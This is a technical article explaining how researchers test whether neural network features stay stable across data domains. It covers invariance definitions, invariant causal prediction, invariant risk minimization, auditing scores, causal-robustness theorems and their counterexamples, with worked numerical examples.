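# Stability of learned features across domains as a test of what a neural network relies on

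## What the stability test is

A neural network that classifies inputs can score well by relying on a cue that only happens to accompany the right answer. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network that detects grass will label most of them correctly but fail on a cow on a beach. The stability test is one way to detect this problem. Researchers take data from several sources, measure what the network has learned in each, and check whether the learned features and their link to the correct answer stay the same across sources. For example, grass accompanies cows more often in some countries than in others, but cows have much the same shape everywhere.

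*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) traces this reasoning to physics and to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a fact is objective if it holds under every admissible change of viewpoint. In statistical terms, one can check invariance only by comparing several distributions, whereas a probability is defined within a single distribution.

### Networks, features and domains

A classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, Φ, turns an input x into a representation, a vector of internal activations that is often several hundred numbers long. The final classifier, w, turns that vector into a label, usually with a single linear layer. The whole network is f(x) = w(Φ(x)). The boundary between the two parts is partly a convention. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that adding any invertible transformation to the end of Φ and undoing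 it at the start of w leaves every output unchanged. A claim about a network's "features" is therefore a claim about one chosen layer and one way of reading it.

A feature is either a measurable property of the input, such as how green the background is, or the direction or unit in the representation that encodes it. A concept is the property people intend the model to use, such as the presence of a cow rather than a pasture, or of a tumour rather than a mark left by the scanner.

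A domain is one source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a camera or a style of prompt. Many papers call it an "environment". Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the examples from all the training domains and minimizes the average error, ignoring which domain each example came from.

Features also differ in how they relate causally to the label. A causal feature is one of the label's causes. An anti-causal feature is an effect of the label, as a symptom is an effect of a disease. A spurious feature predicts the label in some data but is neither its cause nor its effect. Arjovsky and colleagues use "spurious" more loosely, for any correlation not expected to hold in the future as it did in the past, so by their usage an unstable symptom is also spurious.

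Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the rule connecting inputs to labels does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In a label shift, the frequency of the labels, P(y), changes, but each class looks the same as before. For example, if a model is moved from a general clinic to a specialist one, far more of the patients will be sick, but with the same symptoms. In a concept shift, the relationship between inputs and labels, P(y|x), changes, so the same input can require a different label.

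*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift cannot be applied when the inputs of the two domains do not overlap. For example, two cameras may never produce the same image, so there is no shared x at which to compare the labels. Using representations reduces the problem, because many different images can have nearly the same Φ(x), but the comparison still covers only values of Φ(x) that occur in both domains.

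### Three meanings of "stable"

To run the test, a researcher freezes the network, passes data from at least two domains through Φ, and compares the results. The researcher might compare any of three things.

- Marginal invariance: the representation has the same distribution in every domain, so P(Φ(X)) does not change. Checking it takes no labels.
- Class-conditional invariance: the representation has the same distribution in every domain once the label is fixed, so P(Φ(X)|Y) does not change.
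- Predictive invariance: the link from representation to label is the same in every domain, so P(Y|Φ(X)) does not change. For someone who already knows the representation, the name of the domain adds no information about the label.

Arjovsky and colleagues state predictive invariance in terms of the two halves of the network, requiring that the same classifier w be the best possible in every domain. Their training method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), is based on this condition.

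A feature can have one of the three kinds of invariance and lack another. Suppose that in every hospital, 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people show a certain symptom. The symptom then has class-conditional invariance. In a hospital where half the patients are sick, a patient with the symptom is sick with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. In a hospital where one patient in ten is sick, the probability is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. Predictive invariance fails, but only because the hospitals have different proportions of sick patients.

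A feature that causes the label tends to show the opposite pattern. Suppose that in every town, a toxin makes 20% of exposed people ill, while 5% of unexposed people are ill anyway. Exposure then predicts illness equally well everywhere, so predictive invariance holds. But if half of one town and a tenth of another are exposed, exposed people make up 80% of the ill in the first town and about 31% in the second, so class-conditional invariance fails. Marginal invariance also fails because the exposure rates differ. Class-conditional and predictive invariance conflict because the label's frequency changes between domains. If that frequency is the same in every domain, a feature with class-conditional invariance also has the other two, by Bayes' rule.

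Marginal invariance is the easiest form of invariance to check and to misuse. *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (2021) warns against enforcing it where the proportions of the labels differ. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, positives make up half of the training domain and 90% of the new one. If the representation has the same distribution in both domains, so do the predictions, and a classifier that is perfect in training will label half of the new inputs positive. At most, it is right about all of those and about the 10% of inputs that are negative, for an accuracy of 60%, whereas labelling every input positive would give 90%. Their paper gives the ceiling as 20%, apparently by mistake, but the argument still holds.

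An extractor that maps every input to the same vector always has marginal and class-conditional invariance. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that it loses predictive invariance when the label frequency changes between domains. If the frequency is constant, the extractor has all three kinds of invariance even though its output carries no information. Stability is therefore only of interest in a feature that also predicts the label.

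### Present, used, intended

People often treat three questions about a feature as one: whether it is present in the representation, whether the model uses it, and whether it is the one the model's designers intended.

Researchers usually test whether a concept is present in a network's activations by training a probe, a small and typically linear classifier, to read it from them. A successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image transformer to count black squares and rectangles, then compared probes with activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changes. In the final layers, probes read the total count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet copying the activations for those patches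 did not change the answer. In the middle layers, where probes recovered the count poorly, copying the activations for a single object's patch from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The task is small and synthetic, but it shows that a probe can succeed where the network does not use the information and do poorly where it does.

The same mismatch can occur between the extractor and the final classifier. According to *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), networks that fail when a background cue stops predicting the label have often learned the intended features quite well, but the last layer puts too much weight on the background. A researcher who examined only Φ would find the intended features and might wrongly conclude that the model relies on them.

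An accurate probe also doesn't guarantee that the feature is labelled correctly. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes for visual concepts often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on things that appear alongside the concept, so a direction labelled "cow" may represent pasture.

Measuring the network alone cannot settle the question of intent. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed how researchers decide that a correlation is bad, and found that few rely on a causal definition. Most researchers ask instead whether the cue is relevant to the task, whether it generalizes, whether a human would use it, or whether using it does harm. These criteria can lead to different judgments. Bell and Wang give the example of the correlation between the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes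 the other, since both follow the phase of the moon, but the correlation is dependable and could be used to predict tides. It would pass a stability test, but whether it should pass depends on what the model is for.

The test therefore gives only indirect evidence about whether a feature is the intended one. If the link between the feature and the label varies a good deal between domains, that is a reason to doubt that the feature is the intended one, but not proof, as the symptom above shows. A stable link is weaker evidence that the feature is the intended one.

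### Why not just measure accuracy on new data?

The most obvious way to test a model on a new domain is to run it there and count its mistakes. The shift gap is the accuracy on the new domain minus the accuracy on the training domains, and a large negative gap is often the first sign of a problem. The standard definition of a shortcut, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), relies on this kind of evidence. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on new examples from the training distribution but fail on data that differ from it systematically, where the intended rule would still work.

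One example is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In training, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and moons only in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures arranged in the same way but does no better than guessing when the positions change, because it learned location rather than shape. A third rule, counting white pixels, would also have worked, since the moons are smaller. No number of pictures from the original distribution can distinguish the three rules, and each new test set can rule out only some of them. For example, varying the size of the objects makes counting pixels fail, but the location rule still works.

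Accuracy has two weaknesses as evidence about features. A model can score well in a second hospital by relying on a cue that both hospitals share, and a bad score does not identify the fault. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) separates four possible faults. The model may have fitted even its training domains poorly. Its representation may fail to separate the classes in the new domain, so that no classifier on top could succeed. The classes may be separable in each domain, but not by a single classifier for both. Or such a classifier may exist, but training may have settled on a different one. Changing the classifier w alone can fix only the last fault, and all four could produce the same number of errors.

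In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) had already similarly criticized judging features by the accuracy of a complete system, and proposed scoring the features directly. They set a threshold for each hidden unit so that it "fires" on about 1% of random inputs. They then found the inputs that activated the unit most strongly, transformed them slightly, and counted how often it kept firing. The score, S = L/G, divides the firing rate on these transformed inputs (L) by the rate on random inputs (G), so a unit that is always on does not score highly. For natural transformations they used video, taking up to five frames on either side of the chosen one. In a convolutional deep belief network, an early design for learning features without labels, the average score for rotation in depth rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second. In stacked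 autoencoders, another such design, deeper layers scored only modestly higher.

This score measures, without using labels, whether a unit keeps responding to its preferred stimulus, which may be a cow or a patch of grass. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to relate individual units to object categories, none of their networks gave good results. Later versions of the test include the relationship between feature and label, and replace small, known transformations with whole domains whose differences nobody has fully listed.

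### Two cues, three domains

Suppose a network has to predict one of two equally common labels from a picture with two cues, shape and colour. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of cases everywhere. Colour agrees in 90% of cases in training domain A, 80% in training domain B, and 10% in a new domain. Given the label, the two cues err independently. The figures are those of Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured-digit task. A rule that follows a single cue is right exactly as often as the cue agrees with the label:

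| Rule | Domain A | Domain B | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |

With A and B of equal size, the colour rule averages 85% in training and the shape rule 75%, so ordinary training favours colour. Combining the cues does not improve training accuracy over colour alone, because colour is the better guide in both A and B when the two disagree. The colour rule's shift gap is 10 − 85 = −75 percentage points, compared with 0 for the shape rule.

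The stability test can detect this before anyone sees the new domain. Because the labels are equally common, the numbers in the table are also the probabilities that the label is the one the cue indicates. That probability is 0.75 for shape in both training domains, but for colour it is 0.9 in A and 0.8 in B, so colour fails both predictive and class-conditional invariance. Colour still satisfies marginal invariance, because half of the pictures have each colour in all three domains, so a researcher who compared only the distribution of colours would see no difference.

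The warning depends on having enough data. With 100 pictures per domain, the standard error of the difference between 90% and 80% is √(0.09/100 + 0.16/100), or 5 points, so the observed gap is two standard errors. If the domains differed by one point instead of ten, reaching the same confidence would take about 10,000 pictures from each.

Now suppose that colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases in both A and B. Colour passes all three checks and is 15 percentage points more accurate than shape, but in the new domain it is still wrong in nine cases out of ten. More pictures from A and B will not help, because colour has the same link to the label in both. The test cannot detect that a cue is unreliable if the cue's link to the label is the same in every domain examined.

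A random split of one dataset can't reveal which features are unstable, because it is designed to give both halves the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that the makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shuffled digits from different writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes, which discarded the information about what is stable from one writer to the next. Splitting on an arbitrary variable can have the opposite effect and make a stable feature look unstable. For example, if the pictures are sorted by whether shape matches the label, shape will look unstable. Lopez-Paz, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Federica Russo, concedes that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing the domains.

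## Theorems that link stability to causes

Several theorems give conditions under which a link that is stable in the domains examined stays stable in new ones, usually by relating the link to the label's causes. They usually start from a structural equation model, a list of equations that each compute one variable from its direct causes plus random noise. Interventions create a new domain by replacing some of these equations. As long as no intervention replaces the label's equation, the link from the label's direct causes to the label is the same in every domain, even if the causes become more or less common. Inferring a cause from an unchanged link is harder.

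### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, found a way to do this for a list of measured features. They assume that some set of features, S*, predicts the label Y through a linear equation:

Y = μ + γ·X + ε

The weights γ are zero for every feature outside S*. The weights and the distribution of the noise ε must be the same in every domain, and the noise must be independent of the features in S*. The features can have any distribution. The direct causes of Y satisfy these conditions if the equations are linear, no intervention acts on Y, and no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. The researcher does not need to know which variables changed between domains.

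The method has three steps:

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, regress Y on the subset and test whether the weights and the distribution of the errors are the same in all domains. The test has a significance level α, such as 5%.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Report only the features that belong to every subset kept.

Suppose there are two features. X₁ is a cause of Y, with variance 1 in domain A and 3 in domain B. Y equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂, an effect of Y, equals Y plus noise. Both noise terms have variance 1 in both domains. With unlimited data, the four subsets give these results:

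| Features used | Best prediction in A | Best prediction in B | Error variance in A and B | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | No |
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| X₂ | 0.67 X₂ | 0.80 X₂ | 0.67 and 0.80 | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂ | 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |

The pair X₁ and X₂ passes even though X₂ is an effect of Y, because Y produces X₂ in the same way in A and B. A feature can therefore belong to a perfectly stable predictor without being a cause. X₁ also passes alone, so step 3 removes X₂ and the method reports only X₁.

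The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every reported feature belongs to S*. The link from S* to Y is constant, so the test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α. If the test keeps S*, then S* is one of the sets being intersected, and the final list can contain only features in S*. Mistakes about other subsets can make the list longer or shorter, but they cannot add a false cause if the test keeps S*. The method therefore needs no correction for the number of subsets tested.

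The guarantee doesn't cover how many causes the method will find. With only one domain there is nothing to compare, so the empty subset passes and the method returns an empty list. Adding several experiments may not help. Suppose Y = U + V + noise and V = −U + noise, where U and the noise in V have the same distribution. One experiment sets U to 0 and another sets V to 0. Y has the same distribution in both experiments as in the original data, so the empty subset passes and the method misses both causes.

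This depends on an exact cancellation. Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, various kinds of experiment are enough to identify every direct cause. One is to fix each feature, in a separate experiment, at a value other than its usual average. Another is to add a single domain that randomly rescales the noise in all the features at once.

The theorems also give some guidance on choosing domains. A researcher can split one dataset by any variable that is not an effect of Y, such as one recorded before Y occurred, and the guarantee still holds. Splitting by Y itself or by one of its effects can make the relationship between Y and its true causes differ between domains.

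Peters and colleagues applied the method to data from experiments that disabled individual yeast genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the experimental data than in ordinary observations, so the empty subset failed. After they accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. That makes YPL273W a plausible cause, but the method would report it only if every other subset that passed also contained it.

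### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction is hard to apply to neural networks. The number of feature subsets to test doubles with each added feature, so 20 features already have over a million. The features must also be plausible causes, which single pixels are not. Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM to learn suitable features from the raw input.

The main example in "Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM) has the same chain of cause, label and effect as the table above, but the noise in Y also varies. X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, while the noise in X₂ still has variance 1. Predictions from X₁ alone now have larger errors in the second domain, so invariant causal prediction rejects X₁, along with the other three subsets. IRM allows the size of the errors to vary and requires only that the best predictor stay the same, which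 is true of X₁ here. For a yes-or-no label, this requirement is the same as predictive invariance, because the best prediction is the probability of "yes".

Ordinary training relies mostly on X₂ here. A regression on both features gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second, because X₂ tracks Y more closely than X₁ does. The model would make enormous errors in a domain where an intervention set X₂ to a million. Minimizing the error in the worst training domain does not solve the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the training errors, and minimizing any such average still puts most of the weight on X₂.

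IRM instead poses a two-level problem. The outer level chooses Φ and w to minimize the total loss, Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where Rᵉ is the average loss in training domain e. The inner level constrains the classifier w to be the best possible one for Φ in each training domain separately. Solving this directly would mean finding each domain's best classifier again after every change to Φ, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty.

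The obvious penalty is the distance between w and each domain's own best classifier, but it would push training by small steps away from the solution IRM is designed to find. Suppose Φ outputs X₁ and c·X₂. If c is tiny but not zero, the best classifier for the first domain gives the second output a weight of 0.91/c to cancel the shrinkage. The distance therefore grows without limit as c approaches 0, then drops to zero at c = 0, which is that solution.

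Arjovsky and colleagues therefore measure how badly w violates the equations that a best least-squares classifier must satisfy. This quantity changes smoothly and is zero exactly when w is optimal. One loophole remains. Multiplying Φ by a small number and w by its inverse leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the penalty as small as one likes. They close it by fixing w, and prove that for linear models it can simply be the number 1. Φ then outputs the prediction itself, and the practical version of IRM minimizes

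Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

where λ sets the weight of invariance against accuracy. The derivative measures whether scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in domain e. In the example, using X₁ as the prediction gives a derivative of zero in both domains. The best prediction from X₂ on the pooled data is 0.968 X₂, with derivatives of about +0.62 in the first domain and −0.62 in the second. The first domain would prefer smaller predictions and the second larger ones. These cancel out in the pooled data, which is why ordinary training does not react to them, but squaring them separately gives a positive penalty.

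A zero penalty is a weaker condition than the original constraint. For example, a model that always outputs 0 has zero penalty, and only the error term discourages it.

Under the assumptions of the linear theorem, a predictor that satisfies the optimality equations in every training domain is invariant in all domains. The theorem assumes that the label depends linearly on some hidden variables Z₁, plus noise that is independent of Z₁ and has mean zero. Other hidden variables, Z₂, can be correlated with Z₁ and with the noise in any way. The model's only input is X, a linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂ from which some linear map can recover Z₁. If X has d dimensions and Φ is a linear map of rank r, meaning it keeps r independent directions, the theorem requires more than d − r + d/r training domains. The domains must also be in "linear general position", which roughly means that each one rules out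 some solutions that the others allow. Two random halves of one dataset fail this condition because they impose the same constraint.

The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, unlike that of Peters and colleagues, does not need the causes to be measured as separate features, but it does need many domains. For a 10-dimensional input, a map of rank 1 needs more than 19 domains and a map of rank 5 needs more than 7. For a 512-dimensional input, a map of rank 1 needs more than 1,023 and a map of rank 256 needs more than 258. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments. In simulations with three training domains, IRM estimated the weights of causes and effects more accurately than ordinary training, usually by orders of magnitude. It was also more accurate than invariant causal prediction, which rejected most of the true causes.

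The link to causes depends on what "all domains" includes. Arjovsky and colleagues include every intervention that leaves the average value of Y, given its direct causes, unchanged and keeps the noise in Y within bounds. Only a predictor based on the direct causes is invariant across such a large set, because for any other feature, some intervention breaks its link to Y. In practice, the possible domains may be far more limited. If a disease will always produce a symptom in the same way at every hospital, a model that ignores the symptom loses useful information to guard against a change that will not happen.

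Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear extractors, which include all deep networks. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that IRM can fail. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with a different objective can still fail almost completely, even when it requires one shared optimum across domains.

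### Auditing a model that is already trained

IRM changes how a network learns, so it cannot help a hospital that has bought a finished model. *From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for this case, the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio (NSR). Computing it requires the model's outputs and data from at least three domains, one of which serves as the reference.

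To score feature j, take each example in domain e, replace its value of j with one drawn at random from the reference domain, and leave the other features alone. The average absolute change in the model's output is its sensitivity to j in that domain, CSRⱼ(e). The ratio compares the sensitivities in all the domains other than the reference:

NSRⱼ = variance of CSRⱼ(e) / (mean of CSRⱼ(e))²

The supporting theorem assumes that causal features have the same distribution in every domain, that the relationship between the causes and the label is also the same, and that each domain adds its own constant to all the spurious features, as a miscalibrated instrument might. In a linear model, changing feature j changes the output by the size of the change times the feature's weight. Sensitivity is therefore the absolute value of the weight times the average distance between a value from domain e and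 a value from the reference. The weight cancels out of the ratio because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For a causal feature, the average distance is the same in every domain, so the ratio is 0. For a spurious feature, the average distance grows with the gap between the two domains' constants, so the ratio is positive unless all the gaps are equal.

When a spurious feature barely varies within a domain, the average distance is just the gap, so gaps of 1 and 3 give a mean of 2, a variance of 1, and a ratio of 1/4. (Vlontzos and colleagues use the sample variance, which is 2 here and gives 1/2.) If one domain lies 1 above the reference and the other 1 below, both gaps are 1 and the ratio is 0, as for a true cause. With only one domain besides the reference, the ratio is always 0. Small gaps are also hard to detect, because halving gaps that are already small compared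 with the variation within a domain divides the ratio by about 16.

Vlontzos and colleagues report simulations that matched the theory, measured by AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen spurious feature scores higher than a randomly chosen causal one. With five or more domains and gaps at least as large as the variation within a domain, the AUROC was 1.000 in all 30 runs. With two domains it was 0.5, no better than guessing. Three domains with constants of 0, 1 and −1 also gave poor results, but changing −1 to −0.4 raised the AUROC to 1.000. The ratio worked almost as well on decision-tree models and a small neural network, with an AUROC of at least 0.992.

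The results on real data are much weaker. The main test used 17,379 records from a bike-sharing scheme, which Vlontzos and colleagues split into five domains by month. Drawing on earlier work, they counted eight of the twelve features as causes of demand, including the hour and the temperature, and four as proxies, such as the season. They took the seven features the ratio ranked as most likely to be causal. With the best versions of the ratio, an average of 75% of these were causes, compared with 58% for the lasso, a regression method that drops weak features. But random picking would average 67%. The best AUROC was 0.69, and the basic linear version scored 0.48. On a wine-quality dataset, 57% of the features picked by the best version were causes, compared with 55% for random picking.

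The bike data also violated the theorem's main assumption, because temperature counted as a cause and its average differed by 6 to 9 °C between domains. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can label causes as spurious when the distribution of the causes shifts. This happens easily. In the earlier toxin example, if 10% of people are exposed in the reference town and 30% and 50% in two others, a linear model with a weight of 1 on exposure has sensitivities of 0.34 and 0.50, so the ratio is about 0.04 instead of 0.

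The computation does not use the labels. For a linear model, the ratio checks the marginal invariance of each feature separately and does not show whether the feature's link to the label is stable. It also does not measure how much the model relies on a feature, because the weight cancels out. Vlontzos and colleagues present this cancellation as an advantage, since a small weight cannot prevent a spurious feature from being detected. But it also means that a harmless feature can get the same score as one that dominates the predictions. The ratio is most useful when other evidence already shows that the domains differ mainly in their equipment or procedures.

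### From robustness back to causes

All three methods use data from several domains to try to identify causes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead start with a system that already performs well under many shifts and ask what it must have learned. They call the system an agent, but it can be an ordinary classifier. It observes, decides, and receives a utility, such as 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Its regret in a domain is the best expected utility achievable there minus its own.

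Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- The decision does not change the parts of the world that determine its utility. Classification usually qualifies, since labelling a scan does not alter the patient.
- No single policy (rule for choosing decisions) is the best one under every distribution.
- The variables that describe the environment include every common cause of the others, though the agent need not observe them all.
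- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so anything it must know here it must also know when it has to work out the shift for itself.

The required set of shifts is very wide. It contains every "local intervention" on every environment variable, including hidden ones, every random mixture of these interventions, and cases where the agent loses some of its inputs. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a value, adding a constant, or swapping yes and no. Mixtures of interventions that fix all the variables can produce any joint distribution. The main exclusions are new variables, changes to the utility, and selection effects, where some cases are more likely than others to enter the data.

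The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. Suppose the agent must guess whether a person is ill, knowing only which interventions have taken place. The illness rates are again 20% with exposure to the toxin and 5% without. If an intervention exposes everyone, the best guess is "healthy". A second intervention then makes a randomly chosen fraction r of people ill. The overall illness rate becomes r + 0.2(1 − r), which passes 50% at r = 0.375, where an optimal agent switches to "ill". An observer who knows the value of r at the switch can solve for the 20%. If the first intervention instead keeps everyone unexposed, the switch comes at r = 0.474, from which the observer can work out the 5%. The two rates differ, so exposure affects illness. If exposure were only a symptom of illness, forcing it would not change the illness rate, and both switches would come at the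 same r.

For longer causal chains, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes. An agent that is optimal under all these shifts reveals the full causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. This holds for almost all tasks that meet the assumptions, and the exceptions require finely tuned parameter values. If the agent has small regret δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove that a good causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under these shifts.

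To handle changes in how common both the features and the labels are, an ordinary classifier must therefore distinguish features that cause the label from features that the label causes. Otherwise it cannot determine whether a shift requires revised predictions, as with the symptom, or unchanged ones, as with the toxin. Labelled data from a single domain generally cannot settle which case applies, however much of it there is. Richens and Everitt conclude that such transfer problems contain a hidden causal discovery problem.

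Five hospitals cover almost none of the shifts that Richens and Everitt's theorem requires, so a model could score well in all five by using a shortcut, without having learned the causes of disease. They expect robustness to a smaller set of shifts to imply some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much. The theorem is also about the information contained in the agent's decisions. It does not imply that any layer of the network holds a separate feature for each cause, so researchers cannot use it directly to choose which activations to examine.

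Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove the assumption that an agent's decisions leave the environment unchanged. Their result covers systems such as a factory robot that moves objects as it works, and extends to sequences of decisions made with incomplete information. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent provides enough information about the environment to determine the best policies for other agents in it.

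## Counterexamples and limits in theory

A feature can keep the same link to the label in every domain without being one of its causes, and a true cause can look unstable. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a simplified causal graph of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. A model learns from one group of patients and is then applied to another group with different skin tones. Skin tone changes how one symptom looks but may have no effect on the other. If it has none, the second symptom is as dependable as the causes, and a model that uses only causes ignores a useful predictor.

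### A stable symptom and an unstable cause

In the linear version of the example, Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where X₁ and X₂ are the causes. The symptoms X₃ and X₄ each equal Y plus their own noise. The causes and all the noise terms have variance 1. In the new population, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each shift upwards by an extra amount t, while X₄ still depends on Y as before.

Suppose there are two training domains, which differ only in the average of X₁. Linear models trained on them have these average squared errors:

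| Features used | Error in training | Error in the new population |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 | 2 + t² |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₂ and X₄ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 | 1/3 + t²/9 |

All four models pass a stability test in training, because the two domains differ only in X₁ and every model uses X₁. IRM and ordinary training both select the model with all four features, which has the lowest training error. That model's error in the new population grows without limit as t increases. Invariant causal prediction returns only X₁, the one feature that all the stable sets share. X₁ is a cause of Y, but X₁ alone is the worst predictor in the table. Y also depends on X₂, so the relationship between X₁ and Y changes when X₂ shifts.

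Using only the two causes is safe, but it gives twice the error of a model that also uses the stable symptom. Even the unstable symptom is worth using if the shift is small. The model with all four features has the lowest error in the table until t passes about 1.22, and it has lower error than the model with only the two causes until t passes about 2.45.

Someone who knew the causal graph and which variables shift could work out the best stable set of features directly. If no two observed variables share a hidden cause, this set contains every feature except the label's shifting effects and anything downstream of them. But training data alone cannot reveal which variables will shift in a population nobody has sampled. With hidden common causes, there may also be exponentially many candidate sets to choose from. Invariant causal prediction rejected every set of genes when Kostin and colleagues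 applied it to gene-expression data with many unobserved influences.

### Forcing representations to match

Some training methods penalize any difference between the domains' representations, which pushes the network towards marginal invariance. The earlier example with 50% and 90% positives showed that this can do harm when label frequencies differ, and Zhao and colleagues (2019) proved a general lower bound on the error. A version of the bound follows from simple counting. Suppose that 30% of the inputs are positive in the training domain and 70% in the new one. If the classifier labels a share q positive in both, its error rates are at least |q − 0.3| and |q − 0.7|, which add up to at least 0.4. More training cannot help, because once the training error is below 40%, reducing it by another percentage point raises the minimum error in the new domain by one point.

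Class-conditional invariance avoids this problem, because it lets the representation's overall distribution change with the label frequencies. But it can still select the wrong feature, as Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, show with a small example. The label is positive when a hidden quantity c is at least 0. The model sees x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a, where a is an offset that depends on the domain, much as a scanner might add a constant to every reading. Within each class, c is spread evenly over a range:

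| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset a | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| c, positives | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| c, negatives | −2 to 0 | −3 to −1 | −2 to 0 |
| x₁, positives | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| x₁, negatives | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 |

In the two training domains, the change in c exactly cancels the change in the offset, so x₁ has class-conditional invariance. The rule "positive if x₁ is at least 1.5" classifies every training example correctly. In the new domain it classifies only a quarter of the positives correctly, so its accuracy is 62.5% if the classes are equally common. The ideal feature, x₁ − x₂, recovers c and classifies every example correctly in all three domains, but it fails the class-conditional check because the range of c differs between domains 1 and 2.

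Checking the other kinds of invariance would not expose the mistake. When the classes are equally common, x₁ also has marginal and predictive invariance in training, while x₁ − x₂ has only predictive invariance. A researcher who preferred the feature that passed the most checks would choose x₁.

Mahajan and colleagues prove that class-conditional invariance leads to a classifier that generalizes if the distribution of the stable feature within each class is the same in every domain. Their experiments suggest that this result is of little help in practice. They built a dataset with two features, one with a simple linear link to the label and one with a more complicated link that was the same in every domain. They added no noise to the simple feature in one training domain, but added it in 10% of cases in the other and in all cases in the new domain. Three methods that enforce class-conditional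 invariance scored between 55.9% and 64.7% in the new domain, compared with 57.6% for ordinary training, even though the stable feature had a similar distribution in both training domains. They conjecture that a network learns the simpler feature first, and then keeps it because the network can satisfy the constraint by shifting that feature's distributions until they match.

They fix this by comparing objects instead of classes. An object is a set of inputs with the same causal features, such as photographs of one person from several angles. The network must give all of them the same representation, whichever domain they come from. In the example above, an object with c = 1.5 has x₁ = 2.5 in domain 1 and 3.5 in domain 2, so x₁ fails this requirement but x₁ − x₂ meets it. On the two-feature dataset, matching raised accuracy in the new domain to 77.8%.

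That experiment matched points by their value of the stable feature, which the network was supposed to discover. True matches are available if someone photographed the same object several times or made altered copies of each image. Otherwise the algorithm has to estimate them. MatchDG, the version for unknown objects, starts from random pairs within a class and refines them as the representation improves. On rotated versions of two image datasets, the true match was among MatchDG's ten nearest candidates about half the time. Mahajan and colleagues also prove that even when the objects are known, different choices of causal features can produce the same data, so no method can identify the true ones from the data alone.

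### Too few domains for IRM

IRM checks predictive invariance, and how well that works depends on the number of training domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* gives an exact threshold for a linear model in which each input mixes invariant features, whose link to the label is the same in every domain, with environmental features, whose link to the label varies by domain. With unlimited data from each domain, and leaving aside degenerate cases, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only if there are more training domains than environmental features.

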